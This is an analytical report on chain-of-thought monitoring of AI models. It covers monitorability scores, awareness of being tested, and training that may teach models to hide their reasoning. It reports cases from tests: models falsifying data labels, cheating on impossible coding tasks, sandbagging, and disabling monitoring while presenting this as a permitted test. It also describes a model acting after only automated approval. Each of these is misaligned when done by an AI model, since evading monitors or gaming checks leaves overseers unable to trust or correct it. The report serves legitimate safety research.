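OpenAI relies on its alignment tests for that. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This favours Astra, but to the extent that the monitor relied on what the models wrote, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would get fewer flags without behaving any better.

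### When the model recognises the test

In the simulated Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one.

In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo believes Astra's low rates of misbehaviour have little value as evidence about its alignment, because Apollo had only three days for its tests and Astra showed a high rate of awareness of being tested. thezvi gives a related example from Gemini 4 Argon, which reasoned that if it hijacked a compiler, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon decided not to do it, but that reason might not apply where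 it expected no researchers.

OpenAI tried to correct for awareness of being tested by excluding every task in which either model had mentioned it. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in the remaining tasks. But this correction depends on the chain of thought, and a model that can control its text could recognise a test without writing so, which would leave those tasks in the sample. OpenAI tracks how reasoning about being tested changes during training because it may not remain legible in the chain of thought.

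Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious action beyond the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited using it. In its chain of thought, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded this, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets. But a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation, and the institute notes that other developers' models did so in earlier incidents before taking unauthorised action.

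The same uncertainty affects tests of monitorability. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on the impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught less of its cheating. When OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable, Astra could not improve on its normal level. A model like this could mislead its developer by reasoning normally in the tests and revealing less once it was in use, without having to appear more monitorable than normal during testing. The developer's score would then overstate how much a monitor can see.

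## How well do monitors catch misbehaviour from the chain of thought?

Premise 3 of the argument is that the monitor reads the reasoning behind a harm and flags it. To test this, researchers need evaluations where they already know what the model did, so they can check whether the monitor is right. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 such evaluations across 24 test environments. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI describe them in full in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

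Other developers have begun to use the tests, but they can only compare models whose raw reasoning they can read. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because the latter exposes its full chain of thought.

### Three kinds of test

In an *intervention* test, researchers give the model the same problem with and without a controlled change, such as a hint towards one answer. This is a hint test in which a monitor reads the chain of thought. If the change affects what the model does, the monitor has to find evidence of that influence in the chain of thought. This is harder than noticing that the behaviour changed, because the monitor has to identify the cause.

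In a *process* test, the model attempts a problem that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list these methods beforehand. A model that gets the right answer must have used one of them, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.

In an *outcome-property* test, the monitor has to predict a property of the model's behaviour that researchers can establish without reading the model's reasoning. For example, if a coding task is impossible to complete honestly, a model that passes all the checks must have cheated. The monitor should find signs of cheating in the reasoning, the actions or both.

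Many of these tests do not involve misbehaviour. In some, the model is only solving a problem, while others concern flattery, bias, or misconduct such as lying and cheating. A good average score therefore mixes evidence about dangerous behaviour with evidence about how well a monitor can follow a math solution.

### How the score works

OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives its simplest form:

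g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. The true-negative rate is the share of cases without the property that it does not flag. The monitor's score is the product of the two, so one that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that never flags anything, because one of the two rates is 0. Accuracy would be misleading here because, if a model cheats in 2% of its runs, a monitor that never flags anything is right 98% of the time.

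Intervention tests need a correction, because a model may give the hinted answer when it would have chosen that answer anyway. The monitor should not lose marks for failing to find an influence that was not there. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, set out how OpenAI's score deals with this. If the model gives the hinted answer with probability *p*₀ without the hint and *p*₁ with it, the hint must have caused at least this fraction of the hinted answers:

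*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Bürger and colleagues used the same fraction in their thyroid experiments. OpenAI divides the monitor's observed true-positive rate by *R*, with a maximum of 1. It then multiplies the result by the geometric mean of the true-negative rates for runs with and without the hint.

Suppose a hint raises the frequency of an answer from 20% to 50%, so *R* is 0.6. Out of 100 runs that end in the hinted answer, the hint caused the answer in at least 60. If the monitor flags 45 of the 100, its corrected true-positive rate is 45/60, or 75%.

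This figure assumes that all 45 flags fell on answers that the hint caused. But a model can mention a hint in a run where it would have given the same answer without it. In the worst case, the monitor flagged all 40 answers that the hint didn't cause and only 5 of the 60 that it did, which is about 8%. Fu and colleagues prove that the corrected rate is an upper limit on how often the monitor detects answers that the intervention caused, and they derive the matching lower limit. The two limits can move in opposite directions. After Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to describe such influences, the upper limit on one set of logic problems rose by 12.45 points and the lower limit fell by 6.22 points.

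The limits coincide if the model never shows the behaviour without the intervention. Testers can therefore get a more informative score by choosing behaviour that is otherwise very rare.

The score is also meaningless for problems where the intervention has no effect. OpenAI originally kept every problem where the hinted behaviour was more frequent with the hint, but this can happen by chance when the number of runs is limited. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter method in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real, and calculate the score from the rest.

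The change removed an apparent decline in monitors' ability to detect sandbagging during one large training run. When Guan and colleagues examined the samples, they found that many supposed sandbagging cases were wrong answers to problems where the instruction to underperform had little effect, and often not the wrong answers the instruction had suggested. The model had probably made mistakes in these cases, so there was no sandbagging to detect. Under the new method, too few problems qualify at that stage of training for OpenAI to report a score.

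### Reasoning, actions and the size of the model

In 2025, OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) puts the average g-mean² at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, but monitorability varied widely between tasks. It was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect flattery in the reasoning.

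In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Davies and Bearman want developers to report this added value. When OpenAI let monitors reason for longer about o4-mini, one of its smaller models, those that could see its chain of thought also improved faster.

Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, presumably because the relevant fact has more places to appear in a longer text. But length is not the only factor, since Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the corresponding standard Gemma model despite having shorter chains of thought on all the evaluations.

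OpenAI also tried to get more text from a model by asking a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". This helped the monitor most when the model's original reasoning was brief. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply to the follow-up and not the new chain of thought, so the new reasoning revealed more than the reply did. OpenAI regards these results as preliminary.

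In the two large reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI examined, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs could not rule out a decline at much larger scales.

Model size had a less favourable effect. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking without text. To measure the effect, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of computation that differed by up to a factor of about 100, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same math, science and coding tasks. It compared how monitorable the models were when they performed equally well.

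A small model that reasoned for a long time could usually come close to the performance of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Suppose a company plans to run a large model with little reasoning and has computing power to spare. Having the large model reason for longer would improve performance the most. Switching to a smaller model that reasons for much longer would result in slightly worse performance but give the monitor more to read. OpenAI uses the term *monitorability tax* for both the performance lost by switching and the extra computation. Users may also have to wait longer, which OpenAI did not include in the tax.

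The estimate of the tax is rough because OpenAI trained each model only once and a medium-sized model did not fit the pattern. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the small models might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. Still, the result suggests that when a monitor cannot follow a developer's best model, the developer could deploy a smaller one for the work where monitoring matters most, rather than abandon the safety case.

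### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI ran a version of the suite on GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. OpenAI did not push the models to evade the monitor, although one test, SHADE-Arena, gives the model a secret harmful side task. The result of the comparison depended on what the monitor could see.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's | Effect of length |
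|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths | The gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher | Higher throughout |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths | Still lower at the greatest lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought more often leave out or weaken the evidence the monitor needs, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. The decline is especially large when both models run at medium reasoning effort, because Astra writes much less than GPT-5.6 Sol at that setting. Comparing chains of thought of equal length would show a smaller drop in monitorability, but a user who selects "medium" for both models gets the full drop.

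On several tests, including impossible coding tasks and health questions with missing evidence, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of matched length. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In those two tests, the intervention changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of the intervention, so having Astra write more would not solve this problem.

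Some of the improvement in the second row is real. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so its answers were more revealing in this test, even though its reasoning was less so. Elsewhere, the higher score doesn't justify trusting Astra more. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it concealed them less skilfully. On the impossible coding tasks, the monitor raised more false alarms for GPT-5.6 Sol, which often did things that looked like cheating.

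Monitors therefore gain less from reading the chain of thought for Astra than they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, monitors that could read Astra's chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions.

### Why a monitor misses misbehaviour

A monitor may miss misbehaviour because the chain of thought contains no evidence of it, or because the monitor does not recognise the evidence that is there. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* by asking what a perfect monitor could learn from the text.

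Their analysis has four variables: the prompt *X*, the chain of thought *Z*, the output *O*, and the property *Y* that the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. A perfect monitor knows how likely the model is to produce each output after a given prompt and chain of thought, and which outputs count as cheating. The uplift *δ* is how much more accurate this monitor is with the chain of thought than with the prompt alone. Anwar and colleagues prove that

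0 ≤ *δ* ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

The conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) measures how much the chain of thought reveals about cheating beyond what the prompt reveals. If it is zero, even a perfect monitor gains nothing from reading the chain of thought.

A model that needs its chain of thought must write something informative about its output, but it may leave out what the monitor is looking for, as in Bürger and colleagues' experiments. Anwar and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small Qwen models on tasks with a loophole in the grading. On two of the tasks, the models wrote what looked like honest reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the loophole, so a monitor would have needed to see the output as well. On one of these tasks, translating mathematical statements into a formal language, the reasoning scored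 4 out of 4 for legibility but only about 1 out of 4 for how completely it covered the steps leading to the answer.

Real monitors also make errors that a perfect one would not, and Anwar and colleagues divide these into two parts. The *information gap* is the monitor's error in predicting from the chain of thought what the model will do. The *elicitation error* is its error in judging whether that behaviour is something it should flag. Together they limit how much accuracy the monitor can lose:

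loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

Suppose an agent writes that it will "bring the check into line with the code" when it is about to change a test so that faulty code passes. A monitor with an information gap does not infer this from the agent's words, while one with an elicitation error does but classifies the change as ordinary maintenance.

A chain of thought can leave out steps without creating an information gap. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. A monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation.

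Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, because these models have little ability to encode their reasoning. The jury that Li and colleagues tested seems to have failed in this way, since it accepted false claims about software flaws despite having a reference answer. A developer can fix such errors more easily than missing evidence, by using a more capable monitor, giving it more time or improving its instructions.

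The information gap disappears if a model monitors itself, since it can predict its own behaviour exactly. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol read its own kind of reasoning in one case and Astra's more compressed style in the other, so Astra's lower score may be partly due to the monitor. Using Astra as its own monitor would test this, but a control argument that assumes Astra might be untrustworthy could not rely on Astra to report its own misbehaviour.

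### Influences that nobody told the model to hide

Many tests of monitors instruct the model to do something wrong and keep it secret. Duzan and Stickland suspected that this makes the misbehaviour too easy to catch, because the model tends to write about the instruction. They built a benchmark in which the same irrelevant detail could influence the model in two ways. In the *explicit* version, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and conceal this. In the *implicit* version, the prompt only mentioned the detail in passing, for example by remarking that people had criticised an airline for its labour practices.

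They tested seven reasoning models on everyday choices, ratings of work such as essays and job applications, very hard exam questions, and programming. For the exam questions, the detail was a pattern in the positions of the right answers to earlier examples. The table shows how often a monitor based on GPT-5 detected the influence when the model's behaviour had changed. The last column shows results when the prompt also included an instruction to focus on relevant factors or ignore background remarks, which a well-meaning developer might add to reduce bias.

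| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard exam questions | 60% | 5% (Grok 3 Mini: 75%) | Not tested |
| Programming | 94% | 93% | 57% |

The added instruction hardly reduced how often the detail changed an everyday choice, but it removed most of the evidence of that influence from the reasoning. A developer who added the instruction to make a model fairer would have made the bias harder to find.

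Duzan and Stickland made the monitor's task easier by telling it exactly which detail to look for. People who labelled 120 of the cases without knowing the monitor's verdict agreed with it 88% of the time. This suggests that most of the misses were due to what the models wrote, and a more careful reader of the same text would not have caught many more. For the three Claude models, however, the monitor could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some of the evidence.

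Choosing an airline is very different from sabotage, and the models could probably take most of these details into account in a single forward pass. To test whether monitors catch more when written reasoning is necessary, Duzan and Stickland split some of the details into chains of facts that a model had to connect in writing. On everyday choices, this raised the monitor's detection rate from 12% to 51%. Emmons and colleagues had found that detection recovered almost completely in a similar experiment with arithmetic. A safety case can therefore rely on necessity to make an influence easier to detect, but the monitor may still miss about half the cases. Two of the stronger models had to write out their reasoning only when the chains had 15 links, while 6 links were enough for the others.

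### Reasoning that excuses the action

A chain of thought can mention the harmful action and still mislead the monitor by giving an acceptable reason for it. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which misleading rationalisations distracted monitors. In Duzan and Stickland's rating tasks, the model had discussed many of the influences that the monitor missed under the added instruction, and had said it would ignore them. Its ratings changed anyway, and the monitor accepted what the model had written.

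OpenAI saw a higher-stakes example in a simulation of its own systems, where it gave Astra an ordinary coding task and a secret instruction to sabotage a safety-related service, such as by disabling monitoring. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that had access to everything except the secret instruction. In one run where it evaded the sensitive monitor, Astra arranged for a model to run without monitoring and presented this as a permitted, limited test within genuine benchmark work. The monitor had access to this action but did not rate it suspicious enough to flag.

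A developer could respond by having another monitor judge the actions without reading the explanation. That monitor would be harder to persuade, but it would lose the evidence of intent that makes the chain of thought useful. The developer would probably need both monitors, with an alarm from either one triggering a review.

The excuse may also be the model's actual reason for acting. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission before taking certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some cases its raw reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. In others, a monitor might see a request, a reply and an action, and conclude that someone had approved it. The same problem arises when a model wrongly concludes that its target is a simulation,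 as models from other developers did before real incidents. Its chain of thought could then faithfully explain why it acted, and a monitor that made the same mistake would not raise an alarm. To judge such cases, the monitor needs facts from outside the chain of thought, such as a record of who gave permission or which systems are real.

### What the tests leave out

A safety case is mostly about severe behaviour that a model may never have shown. Researchers cannot calculate a true-positive rate without positive examples, and OpenAI does not report an outcome-property score based on fewer than three. Engels and colleagues had no positive examples on the one outcome-property dataset OpenAI had released, because DiffusionGemma did not misbehave. This problem will grow if models become better aligned. Researchers can still use the neutral tests, but OpenAI says it is an open question how well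 those predict failures in real use.

Researchers can create severe examples by telling a model to misbehave, as OpenAI did in its sabotage tests, but Duzan and Stickland's results suggest that monitors may catch such behaviour more easily than behaviour that arises by itself. The safety case needs evidence about serious harm that nobody scripted, and the natural examples researchers have involve only mild influences. Duzan and Stickland propose training models to have the bad tendency itself, so that researchers can try monitors on models that misbehave without instructions.

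Long tasks are another gap. Within the suite, more reasoning usually helps the monitor, but that doesn't mean an agent is easier to monitor after a week of work than after an hour. A single harmful step may be surrounded by a great deal of ordinary text, and the text may become less legible in later steps, as the UK institute suspects of Astra's. The institute also found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. An outside monitor that depended on those summaries could have had nothing to read for most of a task, even if the raw text was informative.

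The monitor used in a test may also be very different from the one in deployment. Testers usually tell their monitor what to look for, but a deployed monitor has to watch for every kind of misbehaviour at once. In OpenAI's sandbagging tests, a monitor built to look for sandbagging caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden sandbagging on WMDP. On the same questions, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which is meant to be its more sensitive layer, caught almost none. A developer that cited the specialised monitor's result in a safety case would be describing a safeguard it was not running.

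A monitor may catch misbehaviour too late to stop it. OpenAI's production system gives each problem a priority, and only the highest-priority problems alert the security team immediately. In the sabotage tests, Astra sometimes avoided the highest priority. If the harm takes an hour and someone reads the lower-priority flag the next morning, premise 3 holds but premise 4 fails.

Developers also cannot flag everything that looks slightly suspicious. A monitor with the earlier example's rates, catching 90% of cheating and clearing 80% of honest work, would produce 200,000 false alarms in a million honest runs. If only ten other runs were harmful, staff would have to find about nine real cases among those false alarms. The developer would have to raise the alarm threshold, and the monitor would then miss more harmful runs than its test score implied.

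## Has training spoiled the evidence?

A monitor can flag only what a model writes, which training shapes. If the reward depends only on the final answer, making the reasoning look innocent does not increase it. But a signal that rewards the chain of thought for how it looks, which researchers call optimisation pressure, may teach the model to leave out anything alarming.

Suppose a model with a harmful plan writes clean reasoning 20% of the time, and a model without one does so 98% of the time. The harmless model is then almost five times as likely as the harmful one to write a clean chain of thought. If training teaches the harmful model to write clean reasoning 90% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and the developer learns almost nothing from a clean chain of thought. Reading more chains of thought would not reveal the problem, because both models now write mostly clean ones.

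### Grading the reasoning

The concern goes back to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025), which found that models penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide their intent and kept cheating.

A coding agent might write "I'll fake this result" and then do so. A grader that can read the reasoning gives the attempt a low score, and training makes everything in it less probable, including the cheating and the sentence about it. In another attempt, the agent fakes the result without writing the sentence. If the grader can't recognise the cheating from the code, it gives a high score, and training makes silent cheating more probable, so after many attempts the agent still cheats but no longer says so in its reasoning.

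If the grader could recognise the cheating from the code alone, the agent would have to stop cheating to get a high score. Direct pressure therefore does the most damage when the actions alone do not reveal the misbehaviour, which is also when the developer most needs the chain of thought.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had applied this kind of pressure by accident. In part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, the language models used as graders could read the chain of thought, and their scores helped determine the reward. OpenAI found the error when it built a system to detect such grading automatically and ran it on past training runs.

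Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, saw a draft of OpenAI's investigation and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, OpenAI used the affected grader on 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The error also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

To check whether the graders had used the reasoning, OpenAI compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly, so any effect of seeing the reasoning was too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the prompt.

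OpenAI also measured monitorability over the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, presumably with the reasoning hidden from the graders, and again saw no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI ran further experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. All but one of these experiments graded the chain of thought in more samples than the training of any released model had. The properties measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have harmed monitorability much.

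### What OpenAI's tests could have missed

Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects that OpenAI's tests could not detect.

In one hypothetical case, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the graded attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those, which make up 15 in every million training attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model gradually stops mentioning the goal but still has it. OpenAI's comparison of graders would not reveal this, because it cannot detect a difference in one attempt out of a thousand. The monitorability score would also stay the same if the rest of the model's reasoning did not change.

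OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this case was unlikely, but they could not share their reasons. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress such goals or other concerning content.

Whether such weak pressure could matter depends on the amount of training. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the graded attempts, which OpenAI's comparison cannot rule out, the pressure would have applied to up to 1.5 billion tokens. This could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published study has used to test how quickly such training damages monitorability. The calculation assumes that weak pressure on many attempts has the same effect as strong pressure on proportionally fewer. OpenAI knows the real scale of the training but treats it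 as commercially sensitive.

OpenAI's further experiments are a partial answer, since most of them involved more affected samples than the released models' training. But a model may stop making rare admissions before its tone changes, so the reviewer wanted similar experiments on rare admissions. They also wanted OpenAI to publish the average difference between the rewards given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This would show how much of the variation in reward came from the reasoning.

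Even in the hypothetical case, the model would probably still write out the reasoning it needed for a damaging action, so a monitor could detect the attempt as it happened. But testers looking for bad motives before release would have lost their evidence. The grading would therefore weaken a trustworthiness argument more than a control argument.

The reviewer's verdict also depended on how much to trust OpenAI. The investigation looks very reasonable if readers assume that the missing information would support OpenAI's conclusion, but "absolutely not convincing" if they assume that OpenAI chose its evidence to persuade them. Reviewers of a safety case presume that a system is unsafe, so they should apply something close to the stricter standard, and OpenAI would have to disclose more to meet it.

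### Anthropic's errors

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents in which Anthropic mistakenly exposed its models' reasoning to oversight during training. With Claude Opus 4, this apparently happened because Anthropic had not been clear internally about whether to avoid it. A technical error later exposed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Another error affected Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

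Anthropic reported in April 2026 that an error had given the code that calculates rewards access to Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating computer interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic did not know how much the error had affected the model's reasoning, but thought it could plausibly have had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

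By August Anthropic had found more errors of this type. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's new estimates of the share of episodes with exposed reasoning: 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the one from April, perhaps because the new estimates count only episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. Anthropic admitted that it had found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them. A news report carried by Webull says that the 2.7% figure is a lower bound and that new controls are meant to reduce exposure to below 0.1%.

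According to thezvi, Anthropic now believes that the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as measured by SHADE-Arena, but sees no evidence that it made the reasoning less faithful. If this summary is accurate, the harm was greater than anything OpenAI found in its own models. The share of exposed episodes does not by itself determine the damage, because reward code can receive the reasoning without using it, as when a program only compares a final number with the right answer. In some of the Mythos Preview episodes, however, the reasoning went to preference models, which score how good a response seems and could reward reasoning that reads well.

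Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, and noted that the models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. OpenAI later disclosed that some of the models' training had mistakenly included grading their reasoning. Outsiders could not tell this from the models' apparent candour.

### Pressure from other parts of training

Training a model on its answers can also change its reasoning, even if the developer hides the reasoning from every grader, because the same network produces both. If graders penalise answers that mention a forbidden shortcut, the model may stop mentioning the shortcut in its reasoning too.

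Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that this spillover affects monitorability more than OpenAI's accidental grading did. Its researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that spillover contributes more to this than Anthropic's accidents. He thinks Anthropic's models do not distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, and sometimes think in the answer, where graders can see it.

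A new model can also inherit habits from older ones. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from previous models. Those models had learned from still earlier models in the same way, going back to some that had an incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Anthropic also passed some of the transcripts through filters that had access to the reasoning. If a filter removes transcripts with alarming reasoning, the new model learns to imitate only the remaining ones.

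The KL penalty, which lowers a model's reward when its text differs too much from what a reference model would write, may also make reasoning unfaithful. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. Only the model trained with the penalty reasoned unfaithfully when it cheated. Perhaps the reference model rarely writes about cheating, so the penalty discourages the model from admitting that it is cheating while the task reward encourages it to cheat. Two runs are too few to establish this.

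Developers can even apply pressure through their own decisions. If staff adjust the training whenever a monitor finds suspicious reasoning, and stop when it finds nothing, they may select a model that the monitor cannot catch. Anthropic tries to avoid this by keeping its main monitors and audits separate from the work of fixing problems. When a monitor or audit reveals a problem, staff build a simple test that reproduces it, try fixes on that test, and use a third kind of data for the training itself. In August 2026, Anthropic also added a classifier to its higher-risk training environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports modifications intended to avoid giving models an incentive to evade the classifier.

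### Training for shorter reasoning

Developers often want models to write less because long chains of thought are slow and expensive. Rewarding a model for brevity directly targets only the length of its reasoning, but the model may shorten that reasoning by leaving out information a monitor needs.

Earlier research on how length penalties affect monitorability had mixed results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although the models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks.

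In October 2026 Lewis-Lim and colleagues published a broader comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on 2,223 competition math problems, using three ways of encouraging brevity:

- *ThinkPrune* cuts off each response at a fixed length and then checks whether it contains the right answer. Responses that are already short enough face no further pressure.
- *L1* puts a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for writing either more or less than that.
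- *Group length penalty* (GLP) compares several responses to the same problem and gives shorter correct ones a higher reward, so it keeps pushing the model to write less.

Faithfulness, again measured by NSG, fell in most of the trained versions, but the amount of text removed did not directly determine the change. GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, and the model's faithfulness score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. On Qwen3-4B, GLP shortened the reasoning by 75%, and the score fell from 32.7% to 23.0%. Changes in the score correlated much more strongly with how consistently the model answered a repeated question (0.87) than with the length of its reasoning (0.46).

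Monitorability held up better. In one test, a monitor had to detect from the chain of thought that information about a user's views had influenced the model's advice. No trained version scored more than 0.08 below its original model on g-mean², the usual monitorability score, even when its reasoning was 70% shorter. In the other test, a misleading remark in a medical question pointed to a wrong answer. Most versions lost 0.1 or less, but all three models lost more than 0.2 under the tightest L1 budget. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

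The models hid the influence of the medical remarks in different ways. Under the tightest budget, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the remark in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. For Qwen3-4B, the share of cases in which it presented the remark as confirmation of its own clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%.

The drop in monitorability depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length. The most compressed Olmo model wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A developer therefore cannot set one safe minimum length for all models, and has to compare each model with its version from before the training.

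The study gives some reason to think that moderate pressure on length is compatible with monitoring, but its evidence covers only influences on single answers. Lewis-Lim and colleagues could not test long tasks with hidden objectives, because even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete those tasks reliably.

### What a developer should record and test

A safety case that relies on the chain of thought should include a record of every training signal that could have changed it. The record should cover:

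- what each grader, filter and human rater could read, in what share of the training, and how much their scores depended on the reasoning;
- every limit, target or penalty on length, and every KL penalty, with the reference model it used;
- which earlier models supplied transcripts, along with the same record for those models;
- changes that staff made to the training because of what a monitor had found.

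The developer also needs evidence that the record is accurate, because OpenAI and Anthropic both found exposures they had not known about. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If those examples are representative of all training, the chance of missing an error that affects 8% of episodes is about 0.02%. The chance rises to 22% for an error affecting 1.5% of episodes, and to 99% for one affecting 0.01%. A developer would need about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance of finding an error at Anthropic's new target of 0.1%.

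Since people can't read that many for every environment, Redwood Research also proposes an automatic check. The developer changes only the reasoning in a training attempt and sees whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a process that caught such errors fairly reliably before training. Developers should check the end of training especially closely, because even a small exposure there may strongly influence the finished model.

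Even with a complete record, the developer would not know how much a signal had changed the reasoning. To find out, it has to compare the model before and after the relevant training stage, checking both monitorability and the rare admissions that an average score might miss. A version trained without the signal would be a better comparison, because monitorability can change during training for other reasons. OpenAI trained such a version for GPT-5.4 Instant, but training a second version may be too expensive for the largest models.

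The safety case should also specify in advance which changes invalidate earlier results. If the developer discovers that a grader saw the reasoning, it should stop counting clean reasoning as evidence of good motives until it has investigated. If it makes the reasoning shorter than it was in the tests, it should repeat the monitorability tests. After further reinforcement learning on answers alone, it should run new tests, including whether the model can control its chain of thought, because Astra's control grew during such training, although earlier models' control had declined.

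Correcting the faulty code does not repair a model that has already learned from it. The developer can return to a version from before the error. According to thezvi, Anthropic did this after a different data bug in the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the model is already in use, the developer needs other safeguards while it investigates. The developer should also keep the model's transcripts out of the training data for later models until it knows the reasoning is sound.

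### Is a less capable model worth it?

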